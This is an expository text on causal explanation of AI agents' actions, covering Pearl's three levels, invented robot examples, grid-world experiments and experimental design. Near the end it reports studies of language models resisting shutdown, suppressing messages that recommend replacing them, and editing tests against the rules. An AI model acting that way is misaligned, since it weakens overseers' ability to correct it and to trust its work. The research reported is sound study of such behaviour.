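
### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to seeing, doing and imagining. For a junction robot whose choices involve chance, the questions are:

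1. Association: in runs where the lamp is green, how often does the robot go left? P(left | green)
2. Intervention: if someone sets the lamp to green, how often does the robot go left? P(left | do(green))
3. Counterfactual: the lamp was green and the robot went left. Would it have gone right in that run if the lamp had been red? P(right_red | green, left)

Here "right_red" means that the robot goes right when the lamp is red and the random inputs are the same as in the actual run. The third formula differs from the others because it combines the actual run with the altered one.

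A medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the three answers can differ. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the others. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this example.

- Seeing: 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients.
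- Doing: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If nobody did, 40% would.
- Imagining: of the untreated patients who died, only 2% would have survived with the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, 89% would have died with it.

The first pair of figures makes the drug look helpful, but the second shows that it harms patients on average. The third shows that the doctors were mostly right when they withheld it. The doctors' prescribing rule is a policy, like a robot's, so the records of a robot's runs can mislead an analyst in the same way.

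Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the second level because an agent learns about its environment by acting on it. An analyst who only reads the log of the agent's runs, however, is still at the first level.

The levels also differ in the evidence they need. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, second-level questions can be answered with randomised trials, but third-level questions require knowledge of the structural equations or at least some of their properties.

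### Why lower levels do not settle higher ones

The third level *collapses* to the second for a system if every causal model that agrees with the system on all second-level questions also agrees with it on all third-level questions. Collapse from the second level to the first is defined the same way. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*, which states that if one draws a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse is zero. Answering a question at one level therefore generally requires knowledge from that level or a higher one.

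The proof constructs rival models. To separate the first two levels, it pairs a system in which some variables depend on others with a second system in which a single hidden variable determines all of them. For instance, a hidden signal might control both the lamp and the robot's direction. Both systems produce the same records, but in the second, setting a visible variable by hand has no effect on the rest. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives a stronger form of this part of the result, that without assumptions the second level never collapses to the first.

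The proof separates the second and third levels by picking two settings of the random inputs that lead to different results under some intervention, and swapping those results with a small probability. The swap keeps the frequency of each result the same under every intervention, but changes how the results of different interventions go together within a single run.

Many rival models can fit the same records. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, considers n variables that always equal one another, because one is random and each of the others copies another variable. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible arrangements, so ten variables allow a billion, all of which produce the same records. Ten interventions are enough to find the right one, because when the experimenter sets a variable to 0, the variables that copy it, directly or through others, are always 0 too, while the rest still vary.

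Exceptions to the theorem are important for agents. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a variable that copies another, for which the third level collapses to the second. A robot that always goes left on green and right on red is such a system. More generally, if a policy chooses by a fixed rule and the analyst has recorded everything it uses, running the policy on an altered input shows what it would have done. Engineers build such agents on purpose, so they need not be rare even though a randomly drawn model would almost never be like them.

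Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem, because an analyst can add assumptions. For example, Emadi shows that an analyst can determine the results of all interventions from records alone if the analyst knows which variables directly affect which, the random inputs are independent of one another, and every combination of values can occur.

### Two robots that no lamp experiment can tell apart

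A pair of invented robots shows the gap between the second and third levels. At the junction, each robot tosses a fair coin that nobody else can see. The coin robot goes left on heads and right on tails. The XOR robot goes left if exactly one of two things is true, that the lamp is green or that the coin shows heads. (XOR, or *exclusive-or*, is the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true.)

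| Lamp | Coin | XOR robot | XOR robot, other lamp colour | Coin robot | Coin robot, other lamp colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | heads | right | left | left | left |
| green | tails | left | right | right | right |
| red | heads | left | right | left | left |
| red | tails | right | left | right | right |

Both robots go left in half of the recorded runs, whatever the colour of the lamp, and they still go left half the time when an experimenter sets the colour. But the other lamp colour would have reversed the XOR robot's direction in every run, while it would never have changed the coin robot's direction.

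Emadi proves a general version of this. His models consist of input-output pairs, in which each output equals either a hidden coin flip or the exclusive-or of that flip and the input. With ten pairs there are 1,024 models. All of them give the same results in every experiment that sets visible variables to fixed values, so no number of such experiments can identify the right one.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. A patient took a treatment and died. Two models predict the same results for a randomised trial, but in one the patient would have died even without the treatment, and in the other the patient would certainly have survived without it.

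These results do not cover experiments on the coin. If the experimenter can hold the coin at heads, for example by replaying the run with the same random seed, two runs, one with each lamp colour, are enough to tell the robots apart, because only the XOR robot changes direction with the lamp. A biased coin would also tell them apart. With heads 90% of the time, the XOR robot would go left in 10% of runs on green and 90% on red, while the coin robot would go left in 90% on either colour.

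Whether the difference matters depends on what the coin is. As policies, the two robots are identical, because each gives both actions a probability of 0.5 under either lamp. Every behaviour measure of the kind Rachum and colleagues define therefore has the same value for both. If the coin is a pseudorandom generator, Beckers would call the difference an implementation detail. But the "coin" might be something the experimenter didn't record, such as a signal from another robot. If that signal later got stuck on heads, the lamp would fully determine the XOR robot's action and still have no effect on the other robot's.

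### Scope and depth

Two further orderings help to place an explanation. They are a synthesis and do not come from any one author.

*Scope* is the range of behaviour an explanation covers. The narrowest scope is one action in one situation, such as a single left turn. A wider scope is a recurring behaviour, such as a habit of turning left at junctions. The widest is behaviour across a range of environments, such as all buildings with lamps of this type.

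*Depth* is how far inside the agent the cited cause lies. An input feature, such as the lamp, is outside the agent or at its edge. A belief or goal is a state that someone attributes to the agent to make sense of many actions together. An internal mechanism is a part of the program or network that produces the action, such as a group of units that passes on the colour of the lamp.

A claim can rank high in one ordering and low in another. "These units are active whenever the robot goes left" concerns an internal mechanism but is only an association, since the units might respond to the turn instead of causing it. "In this run, the robot would have gone right had the lamp been red" is a counterfactual, but its scope is one action and it goes no deeper than an input feature. "In fifty buildings, robots turned left more often when the lamp was green" has a wide scope but is also only an association.

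An explanation's scope and level are independent. Repeating the lamp experiment in a thousand buildings would widen the scope, but it would not distinguish the XOR robot from the coin robot as long as the coin stayed fair. A higher-level explanation can likewise fail outside the conditions in which it was tested. One agent studied by Déletang and colleagues collected a reward in about 97% of ordinary test runs, but in only 23% when they moved the reward to the opposite side of the room.

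Depth and level are more closely connected, because reading the program can provide the equations needed to answer third-level questions. An engineer who inspected the two robots' programs would see that only one of them uses the lamp. With a large neural network, people usually replace the thousands of internal values with a simpler description, such as "the robot believes the parcel is on the left". *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem for such simplified models. A simplified model may match the network in every recorded run and still incorrectly predict what happens when someone intervenes.

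The word "mechanistic" does not reliably indicate how deep an explanation is. Déletang and colleagues use it for statements such as "the agent prefers green apples to red ones", which leave out the workings of the network. In depth, such a statement ranks as a claim about the agent's preferences, and the evidence for it comes from changing the agent's surroundings.

The ranking by Dazeley and colleagues also differs from an ordering by depth. They put methods that examine a network's units at the zero-order level, because these methods do not explain an agent's intentions. An ordering by depth ranks the same methods as the deepest.

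The framework separates the type of question from the cause cited. It has seven components: perception, expectation, disposition, goal, event, action and outcome. Arrows show which components can cause which others, so a complete explanation might run from an event through a change of goal to an action. For perception, the framework lists several types of question, including how the perceived state contributed to the action and what change in that state would have led to a different action. A counterfactual question is therefore one of several types that a user can ask about the same component.

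They also note that many agents cannot support the higher explanations in their ranking. An agent that learns by trial and error, without a model of its environment, learns something closer to a habit than a goal. If an agent has only one preset goal, naming that goal adds little. In 2021 they knew of no work that explained a reinforcement-learning agent's actions by the expectations of others. They suggest that an agent begin a conversation at the Nth-order level, so it would start with the kind of claim that researchers had the least experience supporting.

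### What an experimenter may write

The following table, also a synthesis, combines the three orderings for the junction robot. The percentages are invented.

| Kind of explanation | Sentence the experimenter may write | Least evidence needed | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | "In the recorded runs, the robot went left 95% of the time on green and 10% on red." | Records with both lamp colours | That the lamp affects the robot |
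| Intervention | "Setting the lamp to green instead of red raised the share of left turns from 20% to 90%." | Trials in which the experimenter set the lamp at random | What the lamp did in any one run |
| Weak counterfactual | "In this run, the robot would have gone right had the lamp been red." | One run of the policy on the altered input. If the policy involves chance, also the random input of the run, or an assumption about it | The same claim with the door or the parcel in another position |
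| Strong counterfactual | "With the door closed, changing the lamp changes the action wherever the parcel is." | A check of every case in the range, or a proof | Any claim about an open door |
| Recurring behaviour | "The robot turns left so often because most of the lamps are green." | A measure of the behaviour, and trials that change the lamps at many junctions | The cause of any one turn |
| Range of environments | "In office buildings of this type, green lamps make left turns more likely." | Trials in a representative sample of those buildings | Claims about other types of building |
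| Goal | "The goal of reaching the depot predicts the robot's choices better than a habit of turning left." | Tests in which the goal and the habit lead to different actions | That some part of the network represents the depot |
| Internal mechanism | "Switching off these units stops the robot from responding to the lamp." | Trials that switch off the units and leave the input unchanged | That these units do nothing else |

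Each row gives the minimum evidence needed for a sentence of that kind, and a stronger claim needs more. For example, "The lamp is the only thing that affects the robot" would also require trials with every other feature. The experimenter should also state the scope of the tests if the sentence omits it, since "setting the lamp to green" may have a different effect in another building.

### Which claims follow from which

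A strong explanation implies the weak one if the strong explanation's range includes the observed case. It also implies a strong explanation over any smaller range with at least two cases. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the examples of the lamp and the open door show.

An intervention result can narrow the possibilities for what would have happened in a particular run, as the success rates did for the delivery robot, but it does not determine which of them would have occurred.

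Bareinboim and colleagues define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an effect that did occur would not have occurred without its cause. Suppose the robot goes left 90% of the time when the experimenter sets the lamp to green and 20% of the time when it is set to red. If the robot went left on green, the same arithmetic as before gives a probability between 0.78 and 0.89 that it would have gone right on red. The experiment therefore shows that most of these left turns depended on the lamp, but it does not show which ones.

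The reverse inference, from counterfactuals to average effects, can fail. A complete list of third-level answers determines every second-level answer, since one can ignore what happened in the actual run, but a single counterfactual statement is not enough. For example, every run of the XOR robot would have gone the other way under a different lamp, yet the lamp's average effect is zero because as many runs would change from left to right as from right to left.

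A lack of correlation also doesn't imply a lack of effect. In another example by Bareinboim and colleagues, half the patients in the records recover whether or not they were treated, but three quarters would recover if everyone were treated. Hidden factors that affect who gets treated happen to cancel the benefit in the records.

Averages can hide effects in the same way even when the experimenter can see everything that affects the action. Suppose the XOR robot used the door instead of a coin, going left if exactly one of "lamp green" and "door open" is true, and the door is open half the time. The lamp changes the action in both door positions, so it provides a strong explanation over door positions. But it does not change the overall share of left turns, so it cannot explain why the robot turns left as often as it does. An experimenter who reported only the average, rather than the results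 for each door position, would miss the lamp's effect.

An explanation at one depth can support some claims at another. If changing the lamp changes the action, some part of the robot must carry information about the lamp to the output. The experiment does not show which part, because many programs can produce the same policy. For the same reason, showing that a goal predicts the robot's choices does not show how the robot produces them. Finding a mechanism that detects the lamp also does not prove that the lamp mattered on a given occasion. For example, when the parcel is on the left and the door is open, the original junction robot goes left whichever colour the lamp is.

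### Different questions, different explanations

One objection is that any ranking is misleading, because people ask for explanations for different reasons and a higher-ranked explanation may be no use to them. A framework described in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation relative to the person asking. The person observes something, T, that does not follow from their model of the system and their beliefs about the situation. An explanation is information that, added to those beliefs, makes T follow. The same sentence can therefore explain the left turn to a visitor but add nothing to what an engineer already knows.

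People may also disagree about which changes are worth considering. Suppose the applicant and the recruiter in Finkbeiner and Siber's hiring system can see all the same facts. The applicant considers only changes she could make herself, but the recruiter also considers a change to her gender. The system can then fail Finkbeiner and Siber's requirement for counterfactual explanations from the applicant's point of view but meet the corresponding requirement from the recruiter's. More evidence would not remove the difference, because neither of them lacks any.

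*RACCER* (2023) distinguishes counterfactual explanations that change past causes from those that give advice for the future. "The robot would have gone right if the lamp had been red at noon" may help an investigator, while "turn the lamp red before the robot arrives" helps an operator.

How satisfying people find an explanation does not follow Pearl's levels or depth either. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that users in several studies preferred counterfactual explanations of a system's decisions to mechanistic ones, and that the counterfactual ones helped them more in predicting the system. In one study, the counterfactual explanation was that a person would have been below the alcohol limit after 3 units, and the "mechanistic" one was that drinking 5 units put the person above it. Neither describes the system's inner workings,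 so this study is little evidence about whether people would prefer an account of the lamp to an account of the network.

Supplying every kind of explanation at once does not solve the problem. Dazeley and colleagues cite a study of 124 non-experts by Anderson, in which participants who received explanations of both what an agent perceived and why it chose its actions understood it better than those who received one kind or none. However, using both kinds took disproportionately more mental effort.

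These findings are good reasons not to treat a higher-level explanation as a better one. Explanations can still be ranked by the evidence they need, because an explanation that satisfies someone may still be false, and a preference for counterfactuals does not reduce the evidence they need. The "even if" explanations that Gajcin and colleagues study answer a different question from counterfactual ones, but both are third-level claims when they concern a particular run, and both then need the same kind of evidence.

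The objection applies more strongly to combining level, scope and depth into one ladder. Suppose one experimenter shows that a group of units is active before most left turns in fifty buildings, and another shows that one particular turn would not have happened if the lamp had been red. The first result has more scope and depth, but the second is at a higher level. Neither implies the other, and no common scale makes either one stronger. A claim clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high in all three orderings and higher in at least one. Even then, it implies the other only if both concern the same cause and the same behaviour.

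The ordering that matters most depends on the decision being made. An operator who wants more robots to go right tomorrow needs an intervention result that applies to tomorrow's conditions, and gains little from knowing what one robot would have done yesterday. Someone investigating yesterday's collision needs the counterfactual about that run, even if it holds for no other run. An engineer who has to repair the robot without changing the lamps needs to know which part of the robot responds to the lamps.

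## Which experiments tell the cause of an action from something that merely goes with it?

Suppose the junction robot's log shows that it nearly always goes left when the lamp is green. The green lamp may cause the turn. But if a dispatcher switches the lamp to green whenever a parcel is waiting on the left, the robot could be responding to the parcel alone, and the log would look the same. The parcel would then be a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes one of them look like a cause of the other.

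An experimenter can separate the two by setting the lamp independently of the parcel. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind built a general method around such experiments and tried it on six small problems.

### Agent, simulator, model, query

The analyst studies the agent's behavior without looking at its network. A simulator runs the trained agent in an environment, records what happens, and lets the analyst rewind a run and change it partway through.

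The analyst first places the agent in a few test environments and interferes with it to find out which questions are worth asking. The analyst then builds a causal model, which consists of a few variables that summarise a run, such as "took the left path", and assumptions about which variables can affect which. The analyst estimates the model's probabilities from simulated runs and uses the model to answer a query, such as P(left | do(green)). Déletang and colleagues recommend also checking the answer in the simulator.

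Their agents are neural networks that move around small grid worlds, where they push objects or walk over them to collect rewards.

### The grass-sand maze

In one of these worlds, the agent walks up a T-shaped maze to find a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. In the standard mazes, the floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. The team trained agent A only in these mazes, and agent B in mazes with all four combinations of floor and pill position.

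They then picked a standard maze at random and decided, again at random, whether to move the pill to the other arm. In a second test they set the floor at random instead. The results come from 1,000 runs:

| Probability that the agent goes | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, in standard mazes with the pill on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, in standard mazes with the pill on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
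| left, when the analyst puts the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the analyst puts the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the analyst makes the floor sand | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the analyst makes the floor grass | 0.987 | 0.497 |

(The published table pairs left with grass in the last two rows, which contradicts the training mazes described in the text. The version here follows the text.)

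In the standard mazes both agents reach the pill almost every time, so watching them there does not reveal that they differ. When the pill is moved, agent A finds it only about half the time. When the floor is changed, agent A follows the floor and agent B ignores it.

The figure 0.996 recurs because the team estimated probabilities starting from a flat prior, which treats all probabilities as equally likely before any data. If an agent goes left in k of n runs, its estimated probability of going left is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that went left in 250 of 250 runs would get 251/252, or 0.996, so the figure probably means that the agent never went the other way.

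### The adjustment formula

Let T be the arm the agent chooses, R the position of the pill and F the type of floor. In the recorded runs, the probability of going left when the pill is on the left is an average over floors:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

The sum is over the two floors f. In the standard mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand, so sand gets all the weight.

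If the analyst places the pill by hand, the same average becomes

If an experiment sets R to left, the probability that T is left is the average of its probabilities at each value f of F, weighted by the probability of each value under that intervention: P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | do(R = left), F = f) · P(F = f | do(R = left)).

Two facts about the maze simplify it. Moving the pill does not change the floor, so the weight P(F = f | do(R = left)) is just P(F = f). And on a given floor, nothing but the pill itself links the pill's position to the agent's choice, so it makes no difference whether the analyst put the pill there or found it there. The result is the *adjustment formula*:

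P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

This formula differs from the first equation only in its weights. Agent A goes left about 99.6% of the time on sand and about 1% of the time on grass. If both floors are equally common, the formula gives ½ × 0.996 + ½ × 0.01, or about 0.50. The reported figures are 0.536 for the left arm and 0.473 for the right. Sampling slightly more mazes with sand than with grass would shift the figures in these directions.

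The effect of the pill is the change in the agent's probability of going left when the pill is placed on the left instead of the right. For agent A, this probability is 0.536 with the pill on the left and 1 − 0.473 = 0.527 with it on the right, a difference of 0.009. The same subtraction for the floor gives 0.983. For agent B, the effects are 0.992 for the pill and 0.012 for the floor.

The formula doesn't work on records from the standard mazes alone, because it needs the probability that the agent goes left on grass with the pill on the left, and that combination never occurs in those mazes, however long the log. The analyst has to create it. If the analyst places the pill by coin toss, the floor is equally likely to be sand or grass wherever the pill is, and a plain count of left turns gives the same answer as the formula. Randomising also removes confounding by variables that nobody has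 thought of, whereas the formula adjusts only for those that the analyst has measured.

The pill's near-zero effect on agent A could be the result of opposite effects on the two floors cancelling, as with the XOR robot. The result for the floor rules this out. If agent A goes left on sand with probability 0.996, averaged over two equally common pill positions, the probability must be at least 0.992 for each. The analyst may therefore claim that in these mazes the floor determines agent A's direction wherever the pill is, which is a strong explanation over pill positions. The experiment does not show whether A responds to the floor's colour or to another property of the tiles, or what it would do in a maze of another shape.

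### Memory inside the agent or outside it

A second experiment examines how an agent keeps information. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows where the reward is, with grass for left and sand for right. The agent sees only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see the cue when it reaches the junction. The experiment used two agents, one with a network layer that stores information between steps and one without.

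Both agents solved the task with probabilities between 0.977 and 0.996, which is surprising for the one without memory. The agents walked along the wall on the side of the reward, so the memoryless agent could have been using its position in place of memory. To test this, the team let each agent see the cue and walk three steps, then pushed it to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the memoryless agent, the probability fell to 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue.

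The push changed the agent's position but not the cue, so the failures show that position carried the information. The successes show that the first agent stored something internally, but not what. It might have remembered the cue, or only which wall it had been following. The team also knew beforehand which agent had a memory layer, so the experiment was partly a check on the method. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) later reported further evidence that reinforcement-learning agents can come to use their surroundings as memory without anyone intending it.

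### One run and a population of agents

The figure of 0.992 in the experiment with two gates and two colours of pill depends on the assumption that half the population are red-seekers and half are green-seekers. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent of each type to represent this population. Each type takes its own colour about 99.6% of the time, so seeing the unknown agent take a red pill raises the probability that it is a red-seeker from 0.5 to 0.996. The probability that it would also have taken red behind the other gate is therefore 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992.

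The counterfactual probability depends on the assumed population of agents, even when the recorded run is the same. If only one agent in a hundred sought red, the agent would be a red-seeker with probability 0.72 after the same observation, and the counterfactual probability would be 0.71. Or suppose there were a third type, as common as the other two, that takes red on the left and green on the right. After taking a red pill on the left, the agent would be about equally likely to be a red-seeker or the third type, and the counterfactual probability would be about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept that the question has no meaningful answer without a suitable reference population.

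### Generalisation, imitation and pathways

The other three experiments use the same tools for different questions.

One kind of experiment tests how far a skill extends. The agent whose success rate fell to 23% when the reward was moved across the room had trained only with rewards in the southern part. Its success probability was 0.986 there, 0.711 in the west and 0.507 in the east. For an agent trained on the whole room, it was at least 0.985 everywhere. Measuring success separately in each quarter of the room showed where the first agent failed, which a single average would have hidden.

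Another experiment tests which of two agents is copying the other. They step left or right at the same moment, and the imitator matches the leader about 90% of the time. Recorded steps can't identify the leader, because the agents agree equally often either way. So the researchers pushed the red agent to the left. If red leads, blue should follow with probability 0.9, but if blue leads, it should go left with probability 0.5. When blue went right, the probability that blue was the leader rose from 0.5 to 0.823. When blue went left, it fell only to 0.361, because a leader would often have gone left anyway. One such result is weak evidence, but if blue followed on five pushes in a row, the odds that red was the leader would be (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 to 1.

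The last experiment traces a *causal pathway*, a chain of causes from the situation to the result. A reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. One agent always takes the key when the door is closed and about half the time when it is open. In its recorded runs the key looks useless, because the agent gets the reward with probability 0.974 with the key and 0.989 without it. The door is a confounder, since the agent leaves the key behind only when the door is open and the key isn't needed. When the analysts controlled whether the agent had the key, the probabilities were 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it.

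To find the effect of the door by way of the key, they multiplied along the chain:

- door closed: 0.998 × 0.979 + 0.002 × 0.497 = 0.978
- door open: 0.513 × 0.979 + 0.487 × 0.497 = 0.744

In each line, the first factor of each product is the probability that A takes or leaves the key, and the second is the probability of reward in that case. The difference is 0.234 for agent A and 0.001 for agent B, so only A's use of the key depends on the door. The size of A's difference should be interpreted cautiously, because 0.979 and 0.497 are averages over open and closed doors, and the key should make no difference when the door is open.

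### Designing a test

The same design works for other agents. For the junction robot, it might go like this:

1. State the hypothesis and its rival. "The robot goes left because the lamp is green, not because the parcel is on the left."
2. Choose variables that the experimenter can set separately. "Lamp green" and "lamp not red" would be a bad pair if the lamp has only two colours.
3. Set the lamp by coin toss in each run, and vary the parcel and the door as well.
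4. Decide beforehand how many runs to make, and make all of them.
5. Report the effect with a margin of error.
6. Repeat the test with the rival cause, setting the parcel by coin toss.

An experiment should also vary the other conditions, because they can change the direction of an effect. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) studied what makes language-model agents misbehave. When the environment immediately blocked misaligned actions, lowering the stakes reduced misbehaviour from 79.7% to 68.4%. With milder feedback, lowering the stakes increased misbehaviour.

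An intervention can also work for an unintended reason, for instance because any interruption makes the agent reconsider. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of why language-model agents fail at long security tasks, guards against this with a placebo. A "rescue" run removes the suspected obstacle, and a placebo run intervenes at the same moment without removing it. Both use the same environment seed, so they can be compared as a pair with *McNemar's test*, which counts only the seeds where the results differ. If the results differed on 12 seeds and the rescue did better on 11, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 0.006.

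Testing a rival cause can change how we interpret a worrying result. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model might have been protecting itself or trying to finish its task under unclear instructions. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. This favours the second explanation, although a model with a weak tendency to protect itself might also obey a clear order.

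### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the robot goes left in half its runs when the lamp is red, and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 0.6 when it is green. With n runs per colour, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.6 × 0.4/n) = 0.7/√n.

By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the lamp has no effect. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.1 = 2.8 × 0.7/√n gives √n = 19.6, so the experimenter needs about 385 runs per colour, or 770 in all. Detecting a rise to 0.55 would take about four times as many.

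With 30 runs per colour, the experimenter would detect the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 only about 12% of the time, so failing to find an effect in such a small test is weak evidence that there is none. The difference between 0.536 and 0.996 in the grass-sand maze is much larger, and 20 runs per condition would have been enough to detect it. Déletang and colleagues reported no margins of error and recommend adding confidence intervals, especially where an underestimate could hide a rare failure.

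The calculation assumes independent runs. A hundred decisions from one run share a history, so they do not count as a hundred runs. Even a thousand runs of one trained agent do not show what the training method generally produces, since another agent trained the same way might behave differently.

If the policy's action probabilities are available, the experimenter can compare them directly and needs far fewer runs. *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (2023) did this with agents that follow written instructions to move through buildings. The researchers forced each agent along a fixed path, edited the instructions, and recorded how the probabilities of its next moves changed.

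### From grid worlds to larger agents

In the grass-sand maze, the analyst could easily see that the floor might matter, but Déletang and colleagues don't expect relevant variables to be this obvious in general. People had to think of every hypothesis and choose every variable, so any variable they missed would go untested. The team saw no clear way to automate this work.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this process for language models. One AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another's responses, proposes causes, and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, a model kept making a coding error, apparently because of misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The system collects 30 responses per prompt, enough to detect large effects but not a change from 0.5 to 0.6. The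 paper treats the measured effects of the edits as facts, but not the investigating model's explanations.

To check whether the experiments were necessary, they also asked AI models to predict which edits would change a behaviour, and gave some of them tools for reading the target model's internal activity. The models with these tools did no better than those that saw only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt in question, but almost never showed whether one caused the other.

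A model's own account of its reasons can also mislead. *Why did my model do that* studied a language model, Kimi K2.5, that reported wrongdoing in a simulated office. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed this behaviour more than any other edit, although ethics was not the most common motive in the model's own explanations.

When there are many candidate causes, an experimenter can randomise all of them at once. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 23 language models in 11 simulated settings. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, such as suppressing a message that recommends replacing the AI. They varied 12 factors independently, including a threat to the AI, a conflict between its goal and its users', and the date, and collected over 600,000 samples. They then fitted the equation

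log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each cᵢ is the effect of factor Fᵢ. Six of the factors should matter to an agent that acts strategically, and the other six should not matter especially to such an agent. The two groups explained the behaviour about equally well. The equation adds up separate effects, so it would average away a reversal like the one that *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* found.

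Järviniemi and colleagues also describe an error they call *circular analysis*. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Misbehaviour would probably decline whatever the researcher removed, because the scenario was chosen for its unusually high rate. To reduce this problem, they adjusted their scenarios on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

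All these experiments make their changes before the agent starts. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise during the run. Each time the agent reaches a decision of a chosen kind, a coin toss determines whether they intervene. The effect of intervening after history h is

b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | h],

where Y(1) is the final outcome with the intervention and Y(0) the outcome without it. The effect depends on what happens afterwards, so they define one version in which later coin tosses continue and another in which no more interventions follow. One run can thus supply several small experiments, and nobody has to rewind it. In coding tasks with contradictory tests, hostile feedback made agents more likely to edit the tests against the rules, but only in certain situations, such as when they had almost finished.

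Shopping agents are often studied because prices and ratings are easy to change. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials in which 17 language models chose between two products. Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one, and 93 points more likely when both products had the same rating. To test whether the model preferred something else about the cheaper products, the researchers also changed the displayed prices to match. The preference disappeared, so the price itself had been the cause.

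Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, shuffled eight products on a page and found that position had a large effect on agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling agents to ignore position did little to change this. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the effect switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, so an explanation of one version of an agent may not apply to the next.

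The closest successor to the grass-sand experiment uses Atari games. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work had found that trained agents follow the opponent instead of the ball, even though maps of what influences their network highlight the ball and both paddles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. This makes the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but the agents' scores dropped.

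Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to other games and also tested people, to check that the changes had not simply made the games harder. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents trained on raw images, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. They conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts. A lower score shows that an agent depended on something the change affected, but a new maze in Ms. Pac-Man alters many things at once, so the score doesn't show which of them mattered. The Pong result supports a more specific explanation, because only the opponent's movement changed.

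## When does an intervention fail to test the explanation?

Changing an agent's situation can produce a clear result without testing the explanation. The change may alter more than the suspected cause, or it may leave that cause unchanged. The experimenter may also measure something other than the behaviour being explained. Critics of saliency maps have documented several such cases.

### Saliency maps

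A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an image to show which pixels matter most for a network's output. Saulières sorts saliency methods into three families. Perturbation methods alter a small region, such as by blurring it, and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods use the weights that some networks assign to parts of their input.

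Suppose blurring the lamp in the junction robot's camera image greatly lowers the probability of a left turn, while blurring the door hardly affects it. The saliency map will be bright at the lamp, but it will not show whether the robot responds to the lamp's colour or its position, or whether the probability fell only because a blurred lamp is unlike anything in the robot's training.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 11 that used the maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had further experimental support.

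Two of those three involved changes to a game. Researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet beside it, and the agent ignored the pellet. They also inverted the triangle of enemy ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left. In the third case, researchers thought a submarine agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they ran the game several more times and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation.

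Some of the other claims were hard to test at all. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what result would show that the agent had not misunderstood. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim in a standard form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

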